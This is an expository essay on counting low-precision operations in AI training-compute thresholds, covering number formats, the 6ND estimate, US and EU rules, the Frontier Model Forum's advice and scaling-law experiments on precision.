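# Whether low-precision operations should count for less in AI compute thresholds

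## What a compute threshold counts, and three ways to treat low precision

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, above which the model's developer takes on extra duties, such as notifying a government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The 2023 US executive order on AI set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend such thresholds as a first filter, mostly on practical grounds. A model with more training compute usually predicts text better, which tends to give it wider abilities, and a developer can calculate training compute before training starts.

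The usual count ignores how precise each operation is. A multiplication of two 16-bit numbers counts as one operation, and so does a multiplication of two 4-bit numbers, although a recent chip can do four or more 4-bit multiplications in the time it takes to do one 16-bit multiplication. This mattered little while developers trained large models in 16 bits or more. But 8-bit training is now common, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a long training run done mostly in 4 bits. A regulator could keep counting every operation as one, count low-precision operations for less, or replace the raw count with a measure closer to capability.

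### Operations, and where 6ND comes from

An operation is one addition or one multiplication. Heim and Koessler don't specify the number format, since training could move from one format to another. A compute threshold counts total operations, which people easily confuse with a chip's speed in operations per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, NVIDIA's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a week at full speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

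Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Each number in the resulting matrix is computed by adding many products, one at a time, to a running sum. *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles* (Patel, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3 in which one such number takes 12,288 multiplications and about as many additions. Chips do each multiplication and addition together, as one multiply-accumulate, which could be counted as one operation or two. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, counts it as two in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, because chip makers' datasheets do, though some software tools count one. The choice is arbitrary, but someone has to make it, because it changes the total by a factor of two, the same factor that is in dispute for 8-bit operations.

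Counting in twos gives the standard estimate, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out. Let N be the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, also called weights) and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some incoming number and adds the product to a sum. That makes 2N operations for the forward pass, the step that produces a prediction. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications for this, each about as large as the forward one: one yields the correction for the layer's own parameters, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. So the backward pass adds 4N, the total per token is 6N, and for the whole run

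C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations, well under both legal thresholds. To reach 2 × 10^26 operations, a developer could train a model with 1 trillion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens.

The formula is approximate, partly because Kaplan and colleagues leave out the computation that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. As a fraction of 2N, that computation equals the text length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width. For a model as wide as GPT-3, it is about 1.4% of 2N at 2,048 tokens and would be nearly seven times 2N at a million. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting, adds two more corrections. Recomputing intermediate results to save memory raises the count from 6N toward 8N. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes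 through only part of the network, N should include only the parameters that the token uses.

The 6ND estimate of training compute does not depend on precision. A developer who switches a run from 16 bits to 4 keeps the same number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), so the estimate does not change.

### Number formats and shared scales

A number's precision, or bit width P, is how many bits a chip uses to store it. Sixteen bits can form 65,536 patterns and four bits only 16, so in 4-bit arithmetic the chip has to round every value to one of at most 16 patterns.

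An integer format spaces its values evenly: INT8, the 8-bit integer, runs from −128 to 127 in steps of one. A floating-point format works like scientific notation. It has a sign bit, some exponent bits that set the order of magnitude, and some mantissa bits that fill in the values between one power of two and the next. With exponent field E, mantissa field M and m mantissa bits, an ordinary value is

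± 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M/2^m),

where the bias is a constant of the format. More exponent bits widen the range and more mantissa bits make the steps finer. FP16 divides its 16 bits into 1 for the sign, 5 for the exponent and 10 for the mantissa. BF16 has 8 and 7 instead, which gives it about the range of the older 32-bit format, FP32, at a much coarser resolution. The shorthand ExMy gives the split. FP8 comes as E4M3, which reaches 448, and as E5M2, which reaches 57,344.

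FP4 is E2M1 and can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. For example, an exponent field of 2, a mantissa field of 1 and a bias of 1 give 2^(2−1) × 1.5 = 3. The uneven spacing helps because a floating-point format puts more of its values near zero than an integer format does, and most values in a neural network lie there, as Patel shows with the weights of one of Meta's Llama models.

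Still, the range from 0.5 to 6 spans only a factor of 12, far too little for a whole matrix of weights. Microscaling formats address this by storing a narrow element e for each number and one scale factor s for each small block of numbers, so that each number's value is s × e. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023), a joint standard of seven technology companies, defines MXFP4 as 32 E2M1 elements with one shared 8-bit scale. The scale has only exponent bits, so it is always a power of two.

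To set a block's scale, the chip takes the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest magnitude and divides it by 4, the largest power of two in FP4. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.9. The scale is then 0.5/4 = 0.125. Dividing 0.9 by the scale gives 7.2, which is above FP4's maximum of 6, so the chip clips it to 6 and later reads it back as 0.75. If the same block contains 0.3 and 0.02, the 0.3 becomes 2.4, rounds to 2 and comes back as 0.25, while the 0.02 becomes 0.16 and rounds to zero.

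NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, keeps the E2M1 elements but shortens the block to 16 and stores the 8-bit scale as E4M3. That scale has mantissa bits, so it can take values between powers of two. A further 32-bit scale covers the whole matrix. In the example above, with the matrix-wide scale set to 1, the block's scale is about 0.156, and 0.9 comes back as 0.94 instead of 0.75. The scale's precision matters more at 4 bits than at 8. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) notes that an E4M3 element spans about 18 doublings and an E2M1 element fewer than four. A poorly chosen scale therefore wastes a large part of the narrower format's range.

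The scales also take up space, so both "four-bit" formats use slightly more than four bits per number. An MXFP4 block needs 8 + 32 × 4 = 136 bits, or 4.25 per number, and an NVFP4 block needs 8 + 16 × 4 = 72 bits, or 4.5 per number. *MXCode* (2026) gives the same figures.

### Mixed precision, and what narrow numbers buy

A "4-bit" training run does some of its arithmetic at higher precision. Even within a single multiply-accumulate, the two inputs have 4 bits but the running sum has many more, because it adds up thousands of small products and many of them would be lost to rounding in a narrow format. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues leave the precision inside the sum to the chip maker. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips produce the final sum in FP32. *CertiSum* (2026) points out that this output needs a separate conversion before it can enter another 4-bit multiplication.

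Whole parts of the model also stay in wider formats. When NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model with NVFP4, it kept 16% of the linear layers (the plain matrix-multiplication layers) in BF16 and the attention components, which relate tokens to one another, in BF16 or FP32. It held the master copy of the weights in FP32 because each training step changes a weight by a tiny amount, which could be lost to rounding in a narrow format. Using different widths for different parts of the computation is called mixed precision. Developers use it because narrow formats can make training unstable. NVIDIA's training diverged when every linear layer was in FP4, and *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (Anand and Su, 2025) reports instability even with 8-bit formats.

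In return, developers get speed. Patel explains that, to a first approximation, the work of adding n-bit integers is proportional to n and the work of multiplying them is proportional to n², because long multiplication repeats the addition once per digit. Halving the width would therefore cut the multiplier's circuitry to about a quarter. The circuit that keeps the wide running sum does not shrink in proportion, however, and it is the largest part in narrow floating-point arithmetic, so the whole unit shrinks by less. When moving data, the same wires and memory can carry two 8-bit numbers in place of one 16-bit number.

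Chip designers have tended to double the peak rate each time they halve the width, but arithmetic doesn't require this ratio. NVIDIA rates 8-bit formats at 2 times the BF16 speed on both its GB200 and GB300 chips. It rates 4-bit formats at 4 times the BF16 speed on the GB200 but 6 times on the GB300, and 6-bit formats at 2 times, the same as 8-bit formats.

A real training run speeds up by less than the increase in peak rate. If all linear layers take equal time in BF16, NVIDIA's split leaves 16% of the work at the old speed and runs 84% four times as fast. The time for these layers falls to 0.16 + 0.84/4 = 0.37 of what it was, a gain of 2.7 times instead of 4. The other steps, which remain in BF16 or FP32, do not speed up, and neither does much of the waiting for other chips. Epoch AI suggests assuming that training a large language model reaches only about 30% of a chip's peak rate, because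 memory and communication slow it down. Faster arithmetic makes those delays a larger share of the total time. According to Patel, NVIDIA's H100 also reaches its power limit before it reaches the 2,000 trillion operations per second it has on paper.

Bit width also matters to outsiders estimating a training run's compute. Epoch AI's second method, used when N and D are unknown, multiplies training time, number of chips, peak rate per chip and the fraction of that peak achieved. The peak rate depends on the number format, so an estimator who assumes 16 bits for an 8-bit run may get about half the true number of operations.

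### Three ways to count

Write C_P for the number of operations in a run whose inputs have P bits. Equal counting adds them all up:

C_equal = Σ C_P.

This is the ordinary meaning of training compute, and 6ND estimates it.

Bit-length weighting makes each operation count in proportion to its width, with a 16-bit operation as the unit:

C_weighted = Σ (P/16) × C_P.

Weighting operations by bit length has an official precedent in the US export rule for advanced chips (Federal Register, 2023). That rule rates a chip by its "total processing performance", which is 2 × the trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × the bit length. A chip reaches the rule's threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. When a multiply-accumulate mixes bit lengths, the rule uses the largest among the inputs to the multiplication, so the width of the running sum doesn't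 affect the rating. The same convention works for training runs, so a multiplication of two FP4 numbers has P = 4 even if its sum is in FP32.

Effective compute starts from the finished model. Choose a measure of performance, such as loss (the model's prediction error on text, where lower is better), and a reference recipe, say 16-bit training with the methods of some fixed year. Let C_ref(L) be the number of operations that the reference recipe needs to reach loss L. Then

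C_effective = C_ref(L),

where L is the loss that the model in question reached. Heim and Koessler describe it similarly, as the compute that would match a given performance without any improvements in algorithms. Bit width drops out of this formula, since any harm from rounding already shows up in L. If a 4-bit run of 2 × 10^26 operations ended at a loss that the reference recipe reaches with 1.8 × 10^26, its effective compute would be 1.8 × 10^26. But better training data or a better architecture would move the figure as well, so this measure answers a wider question than how to treat precision.

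The first two rules need only the operations and their widths. Here is what they give for three runs of 2 × 10^26 operations, each in a single precision throughout:

| Precision of the run | Equal counting | Bit-length weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit | 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 4-bit | 2 × 10^26 | 0.5 × 10^26 |

If a duty applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, all three runs are covered under equal counting. Under weighting, only the 16-bit run is covered, because the 8-bit run's weighted total is exactly 10^26 and the 4-bit run's is half that. Yet all three models could have the same number of parameters and the same training text.

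Mixed precision reduces the contrast but doesn't remove it. If 16% of the operations in the "4-bit" run use 16 bits and the rest use 4, the run's weighted count is 0.37 × 2 × 10^26, or 0.74 × 10^26. If all the operations use 4 bits, counting the stored scale bits would change P from 4 to 4.5 and raise the weighted count only to about 0.56 × 10^26.

The factor 0.37 matches the one above for training time because, on a GB200, an FP4 operation has a quarter of the weight of a BF16 operation and takes a quarter of the time at peak rates. The weighted count is therefore close to a measure of how long the chips were busy. In other cases the weights match the time less closely. On a GB300, a 4-bit operation takes a sixth of the time but still counts as a quarter, and a 6-bit operation takes half the time but counts as 0.375. Something like chip time is sensible to measure for an export rule, which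 limits how much computing capacity leaves the country, but a threshold for models has a different purpose.

### Two tests

Thresholds are meant to identify models that may be dangerous, so one test of a counting rule is whether the count tracks capability. Two models with the same count should be about equally capable, whatever number formats their developers chose. Weighting low-precision operations too lightly would leave some capable models below the threshold, while weighting them too heavily would put some weak models above it.

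The other test is whether a developer can lower the count without lowering capability. Heim and Koessler use a longer list of criteria, including "risk-tracking" and "difficulty of circumvention", which are close to these two tests. They argue that training compute is fairly hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it will generally end up with a weaker model. That is convincing when the developer uses less compute by cutting parameters or tokens. Under bit-length weighting, however, a developer could cut the count by up to three quarters by changing the number format, without changing N or D. How much capability the model would lose has to be measured.

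## What laws and the industry body say about precision

Governments have so far set compute thresholds for models as plain counts of operations. Most of the legal texts don't mention precision, so the natural reading is that operations count equally at any precision, though these texts don't state that explicitly. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act and a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, do address precision, and both call for equal counting. The texts are less clear about how EU law treats integer arithmetic and which number format to assume when a rule concerns the speed of a computing cluster.

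### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023).

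The phrase covers both families of number formats, so multiplying two INT8 numbers counts, as does multiplying two FP4 numbers. It doesn't mention bit width or a reference format from which a company could work out a weight. To apply bit-length weighting, a company would have to assume a factor, such as P/16, that isn't in the text.

Still, this is an inference from what the drafters did not say. They may not have thought about 4-bit training in 2023, when developers trained large models in wider formats. They also did not specify whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two.

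President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The order's wording stayed in use because lawmakers and officials had already started to copy it.

### Commerce's 2024 proposal and the speed of clusters

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, proposed a standing rule to carry out the order. Companies would have to notify BIS each quarter of any training run, under way or planned for the next six months, that used more than 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" (Federal Register, 2024). Because integer and floating-point operations are listed only as examples, operations on other kinds of numbers would count too.

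BIS also added a note that one multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, "consistent with industry conventions", but it gave no discount for low-precision formats. The drafters had thought about how to count operations, and they knew how to write such a discount, because the bureau's chip controls of October 2023 already multiplied operations by bit length. The lack of a discount in the proposal is therefore better evidence for equal counting than the lack of one in the order.

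The proposal's second trigger was for hardware. A company would have to report a cluster if its machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second and its theoretical maximum was greater than 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". Sparsity is a feature that lets some chips skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and chip makers often advertise the doubled speed that results. BIS excluded that doubling but did not mention the one that comes from halving the bit width, which the same datasheets also list.

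The omission can determine whether a company has to report. NVIDIA rates its H100 chip at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, and at twice that for 8-bit operations. A cluster would therefore need about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, but about 51,000 at 8 bits. A company with 75,000 H100s would have to report if 8-bit operations counted, but not if only 16-bit operations did. The gap is wider for newer chips. Compared with 16 bits, reaching the threshold at 4 bits would take a quarter as many chips for the GB200 and a sixth as many for the GB300.

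The words "theoretical maximum" suggest using the fastest format that the chip supports, and "for AI training" limits the choice to formats that developers can train in. In 2024 the fastest such format was arguably 8-bit, though NVIDIA's 4-bit training run would now support using 4-bit. The wording supports the 16-bit peak least, although many people would quote it by habit.

Another way to choose is to compare the two thresholds. At 10^20 operations per second, a cluster running at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. At 30% of peak, the share Epoch AI suggests assuming, it would take about 39 days. Both figures assume that the owner trains in the same format BIS used to determine the peak. If BIS used a GB200 cluster's 4-bit peak and the owner trained in BF16, the run would take about five months instead of 39 days.

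If the cluster threshold is meant to find hardware that could soon produce a reportable model, the right precision is the one the owner will train in. BIS would usually not know that in advance, so the cautious choice would be the fastest format in which developers can train successfully. Even if operations at every precision count equally toward the model threshold, a rule about speed still has to name a format or say how to choose one.

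BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. The comment period closed in October 2024, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November. The executive order on which the rule was based was revoked two months later.

### The export control on model weights

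In January 2025, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the same threshold for export controls. It created an export control entry, 4E091, for the parameters of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Sending these parameters abroad would require a licence unless the developer had published them or the model fell under an exclusion tied to the capability of the best published model.

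A BIS technical note defines operations as "mathematical operations used for pre-training and any subsequent training". The count must include the operations required for every step of the forward and backward passes, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". One could read this phrase as covering precision, since a number format is a choice about implementation, and developers pick narrow formats largely because hardware is slow at wide ones. On that reading, BIS required operations to count equally at any precision, though it didn't say so explicitly.

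The phrase more directly concerns which steps of training to include. It bases the count on the operations that the model's mathematics requires, regardless of what a particular chip executed. Recomputing intermediate results to save memory, for example, would probably not count, because it is only part of the implementation. This narrower reading also implies that precision doesn't affect the count, since multiplying an input by a parameter is one mathematical operation whether the chip stores the two numbers in 16 bits or in 4.

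BIS illustrates the count with a single-layer model and gets the usual 6ND, without using bit width anywhere in the calculation. It counts each forward pass as N multiply-accumulates, "or (assuming floating point arithmetic) 2N FLOP" (floating-point operations).

Integer arithmetic probably doesn't need a different formula, though the words in parentheses could suggest it does. The definition covers "mathematical operations" in general, and the parentheses only explain why the unit is FLOP. The note leaves a more awkward gap by giving the work in both multiply-accumulates and FLOP without stating plainly, as the 2024 proposal did, that each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. BIS presumably meant the 6ND total, since the example ends with it.

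The note is much more detailed about synthetic data. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involve unpublished data generated by one other model, the operations used to generate that data also count. If the other model's parameters are unpublished too, the operations used to train it count as well. Officials who wrote rules this detailed would probably have mentioned a discount for 8-bit arithmetic if they had wanted one.

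In the same rule, BIS tightened its controls on chips under entry 3A090, which measures chips by total processing performance, the measure that multiplies by bit length. The bureau therefore weighted operations by precision for chips but not for models. This is probably the best textual evidence that a US agency left precision out of a model threshold on purpose, though BIS gave no reason.

Exporters never had to apply the definition. Two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), BIS announced that the Commerce Department had begun to rescind the rule, and the responsible under secretary told officials not to enforce it.

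### State laws

The federal texts are gone, but state laws have used similar wording. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, follows the executive order in defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, used the Commerce proposal's wording, which puts "e.g." before the two kinds of arithmetic. It also required a training cost above $100 million. Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's.

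Both formulas include integer operations, and neither mentions bit width. As under the executive order, a developer in California who wanted to discount FP8 operations would find no weight in the text to apply. The definition also doesn't specify that operations count equally at every precision.

### The EU's definition of a floating-point operation

The EU's AI Act is narrower on its face. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses a systemic risk, when its training computation, "measured in floating point operations", exceeds 10^25. Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which it describes as typically represented by "an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base".

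"Fixed precision" can refer to any precision. The FP4 value 1.5, for example, is the integer 3 times 2^−1, which fits the definition as well as any FP32 value does. The definition therefore covers narrow floating-point formats and gives no basis for counting an operation in them as less than one operation.

The word "assignment" is odd because an assignment stores a value without doing arithmetic on it, and the 6ND formula excludes such steps. If developers took the word literally, they would have to count every floating-point number that a chip copies or saves, and the total would depend heavily on how the software moves data. The Commission's worked examples leave out assignments, which is a good reason for developers to do the same.

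Read literally, the EU AI Act doesn't count a multiplication of two plain INT8 numbers, because it involves no floating-point number. US texts that name integer operations avoid this problem. In the EU, a developer who trained mostly in integers could argue that only the floating-point steps belong in the total, and those might be a small share of the operations.

The argument is weaker for block formats. If a block of 8-bit integers shares a scale that is a power of two, each stored value is an integer times a power of a fixed base. Such a value almost exactly fits the Act's description of a floating-point number, even though the chip's multiplier handles only the integer part. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk when it falls below the threshold for the presumption.

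### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission (2025) gave the clearest official answer on precision in its July 2025 guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. The annex on estimating training compute says that, whatever the estimation method, "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision", so an FP4 operation counts as much as an FP32 one.

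The guidelines give no reason for this sentence, and it doesn't fully settle whether integer operations count. "All operations" is broad enough to include them, but "floating-point precision" suggests that the drafters had only floating-point formats in mind. Guidelines also can't change a definition in the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what that definition means. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), on artificialintelligenceact.eu, described the July text as a draft awaiting translation and formal adoption. The Commission may also revise the guidelines based on experience.

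Developers may use either of two methods. The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires, and for large dense language models the annex gives the approximation 6ND. Six of the eight worked examples use it, and a developer can apply it without knowing the run's number format.

The hardware-based method, which is the same as Epoch AI's second method, does depend on the number format, because it starts from each chip's peak speed. In one example, a developer used H100 chips for a total of 370,000 hours. The Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 operations. It doesn't say that 989 trillion is the 16-bit rate. If the developer had trained in 8 bits at the same utilisation, the correct peak would have been twice as high and the total about 1.3 × 10^24.

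The annex doesn't explicitly require developers to match the peak throughput to the number format, but they have to, because using the wrong peak would produce an error far larger than the 30% the Commission allows around the reported estimate. Equal counting gives every operation the same weight, but developers must still account for precision when estimating how many operations took place.

The choice of peak speed makes no difference to the compute estimate if the developer calculates utilisation by dividing the chip's measured speed by that same peak, because the peak then cancels out. For example, an H100 that performs 400 trillion operations per second during an 8-bit run reaches about 40% of its 16-bit peak, or about 20% of its 8-bit peak, and multiplying either percentage by the corresponding peak gives 400 trillion. The choice does matter when the developer assumes a utilisation,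 as the Commission's example does, or takes it from a monitoring tool that reports only how much of the time the chip was busy.

The Commission prescribes a weighted average of peak speeds for a cluster with several types of chip, but the annex leaves developers to decide how to handle a run with several number formats. NVIDIA's mixture of BF16 and FP4 on GB200 chips has a combined peak of about 2.7 times the BF16 rate. The true figure would be about 68% of the estimate, just outside the margin, if a developer assumed the pure FP4 rate at the same utilisation, and 2.7 times the estimate if they assumed the BF16 rate.

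These gaps have become more pressing because, according to the guidelines, the Commission can enforce the duties with fines from 2 August 2026. For an ordinary language model, the easiest solution is to use 6ND and keep the hardware-based estimate as a check.

### The Frontier Model Forum's recommendation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes the same position as the Commission. Its *Measuring Training Compute* recommends that "any numerical operation be counted the same regardless of precision", because "the primary driver of capabilities is the total number of operations". It mentions both floating-point and integer arithmetic, so it has no gap like the one in the AI Act.

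The Forum's reason is a factual claim, for which it refers to expert consensus and cites no experiment. Equal counting can work even if lower precision does some harm, as long as precision matters much less than the number of operations. If a model trained in 8 bits were as good as one trained in 16 bits with 3% fewer operations, the difference would be too small to matter for a threshold. The Forum itself accepts approximations that change a total by less than 5%. But if a 4-bit run were only as good as a 16-bit run with half as many operations, equal counting would overstate the 4-bit run by a factor of two. The brief names FP16 and FP8 as examples and doesn't discuss 4-bit training, where the loss is more likely to be large.

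The Forum also concedes that the "underlying computational workload may differ based on precision". That difference would support weighting operations by bit-length if a threshold were supposed to measure spending or chip use, but the Forum's argument is about what an operation contributes to the model. The Forum describes training compute as a proxy for capability, and would prefer thresholds based more directly on capabilities once those are ready.

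Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and companies like these have to comply with the thresholds. The Forum recommended a rule that gives them higher totals than bit-length weighting would, which makes its advice more credible than if it had recommended a rule that lowered their totals.

Equal counting probably does little harm to the largest developers, however, because they can expect their biggest models to exceed 10^26 operations whether or not low-precision operations count for less. It also spares them from recording the format of every operation and from telling a regulator about training methods they may want to keep secret. A smaller competitor that trains in 8 bits near the threshold has more to lose from equal counting.

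Several of the Forum's other recommendations would reduce what its members count or report. Developers would leave out recomputed intermediate results and discarded branches of a training project, and would report only the best variant of each model in a fixed period, such as six months. The Commission also excludes recomputation and failed experiments, so these choices aren't necessarily self-serving. But the brief is better evidence of what developers find practical than of how much a low-precision operation adds to a model's capability.

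The Forum also accepts estimates that multiply chip-days by peak speed, and like the Commission it doesn't specify the format for the peak.

### Why chip controls use bit length

Officials applying US chip controls need a single score for each chip, but a chip has a different peak speed for each number format, and they can't know which format the buyer will use. The rule multiplies each peak speed by the format's bit length, which makes the scores nearly equal, and uses the highest. An H100 scores about 15,800 at both 16 bits (989 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8). Model thresholds don't have this problem, because by the time a training run is finished, the developer has chosen the formats and the operations add up to a single total. It is still unclear how much the low-precision operations contributed to the model, which can't be determined from a chip's peak speeds.

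## Controlled experiments on training precision and model quality

The most direct way to learn what a low-precision operation contributes is to train the same model twice on the same text and change only the number format. Both runs use the same number of operations, so if the low-precision run ends with a clearly higher loss, counting the operations equally overstates what the low-precision ones contributed. Researchers have compared formats across well over a thousand training runs, nearly all of them small. At 8 bits, they found little harm as long as training stayed stable. At 4 bits, the extra loss depends heavily on how the developer rounds, and estimates range from under 1% to about 6%.

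### Low precision as a smaller model

In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) proposed that training in low precision is like training a smaller model. They trained 465 language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, they did more than 20 runs, varying the bit width of the weights, the activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) and the attention cache (stored numbers that let the model relate a token to earlier ones). The widths ranged from 3 to 12 bits, with BF16 runs for comparison.

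They started from the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 to predict loss from parameters N and training tokens D:

L = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E.

The first term falls as the model grows, and the second falls as the training text grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from training runs. To include precision, Kumar and colleagues replaced N with an effective parameter count:

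N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv)).

The three factors apply to the weights, the activations and the attention cache, respectively. Each factor is close to 1 when its bit width P is large and drops as P falls. A larger γ makes the drop begin at a higher bit width. If all three parts have the same bit width, the product of the factors is the effective-parameter fraction f(P), the share of parameters that still contributes to lowering the loss. A model with f(P) = 0.5 would reach the same loss as a high-precision model with half as many parameters, trained on the same text.

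Multiplying the factors assumes that the three kinds of rounding harm the model independently. Kumar and colleagues tested this by estimating the constants from runs in which only one part used low precision. Those constants predicted the results of runs with several low-precision parts about as well as constants fitted to all parts together.

The evidence that low precision reduces the effective number of parameters (N), rather than the effective amount of data (D), is weaker. On runs held out from the fit, the law that shrinks N explained 82% of the variation in loss. A version that shrinks D instead explained 74%, and one that shrinks both explained 84% but needed another constant. Kumar and colleagues kept the simpler law.

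The paper's fitted constants must be used with offsets that appear only in an appendix, which make each factor 1 − e^(n − P/γ). With the offsets, f(P) is about 0.83 at 8 bits and 0.19 at 4 bits, which fits the paper's remark that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. Without them, f(P) is 0.92 at 8 bits and 0.64 at 4 bits, which makes 4-bit training look much better than it was in these experiments. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the full law gives a loss about 0.5% higher at 8 bits than at 16, and about 6% higher at 4 bits.

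Kumar and colleagues then asked which precision gives the lowest loss for a fixed cost of C = (6/16) × N × D × P. This cost is the same as the bit-length-weighted count of a run in a single precision. Rearranging it gives

N_eff × D = (16/6) × C × f(P)/P,

so the best precision is the one with the highest f(P)/P, whatever the budget. They put it at 7 to 8 bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the cost of an operation and removes about a sixth of the effective parameters, which is a good trade. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the cost again but removes more than three quarters of the effective parameters that were left. If the developer has already fixed N, the best precision rises slowly with the budget, because a bigger model can no longer make up for the loss.

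This optimum is for quality per unit of weighted compute, which is close to chip time. It shows that the weighted compute saved by 8-bit training outweighs the loss in quality, but not that an 8-bit operation contributes as much to quality as a 16-bit one.

The experiments also differ from real low-precision training, in some ways that probably understate the harm from low precision and others that probably overstate it. Kumar and colleagues only simulated low precision, by rounding the numbers and then multiplying them at higher precision. They rounded only in the forward pass, although their compute formula counts the backward pass at P bits too, and rounding in the backward pass as well would probably do more harm. But they fitted the law to integer formats and used a single scale for each matrix of activations. Microscaling formats are much finer, with a separate scale for each block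 of 16 or 32 numbers, so a modern 4-bit recipe should do better than the law predicts.

They also measured only loss, not performance on tasks. They warn that their constants are "unlikely to be useful" elsewhere because the values depend on the architecture and dataset. As a check, they trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters in floating-point formats. The best precision was again near 7 to 8 bits, but the integer-based law matched the results less well at 4 bits.

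### When more training text hurts

Developers mostly train in floating-point formats. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), by a team from Tencent and three universities, reports that Kumar and colleagues' law fits these formats poorly at low precision. The team trained 366 models with 41 to 679 million parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens, again with simulated rounding. The law fit worst for E1M1, a 3-bit format, so the disagreement is partly about formats narrower than those in dispute for compute thresholds.

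The team left N unchanged and added a penalty to the Chinchilla law:

penalty = (D^β / N^α) × log₂ S / (γ × (x + 0.5)^δ × (m + 0.5)^ν).

x and m are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, and S is how many values share a scale. The fitted δ and ν are both close to 3, so the penalty falls steeply with each added bit of either kind. If every value has its own scale (S = 1), the penalty disappears.

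The two laws disagree most about long training runs. In Kumar and colleagues' law, the harm from low-precision training doesn't depend on the amount of text. In the Tencent team's law, it grows with D, while the benefit of adding text shrinks. At some critical data size the two cancel, and from then on more text raises the loss. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the team puts this point at 27 trillion tokens in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4. If that is right, the last operations of a very long FP4 run would make the model worse, yet both equal counting and bit-length weighting would add them to the total. (Kumar and colleagues also found that extra text can do harm, but in models trained in 16 bits and rounded afterwards.)

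The longest runs used to fit the law had 100 billion tokens, so both critical sizes are extrapolations, but the team checked the law against models of 1.2, 7 and 70 billion parameters and reported accurate predictions. The critical size rises with model size and falls as block size increases. For an 8-billion-parameter model in FP4 with blocks of 16, the formula gives about 1.1 trillion tokens.

For shorter runs, the same formula predicts a much smaller increase in loss from FP4 than Kumar and colleagues' law does. With 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens and blocks of 128, it gives a loss about 0.6% higher than in BF16, a tenth of the earlier estimate.

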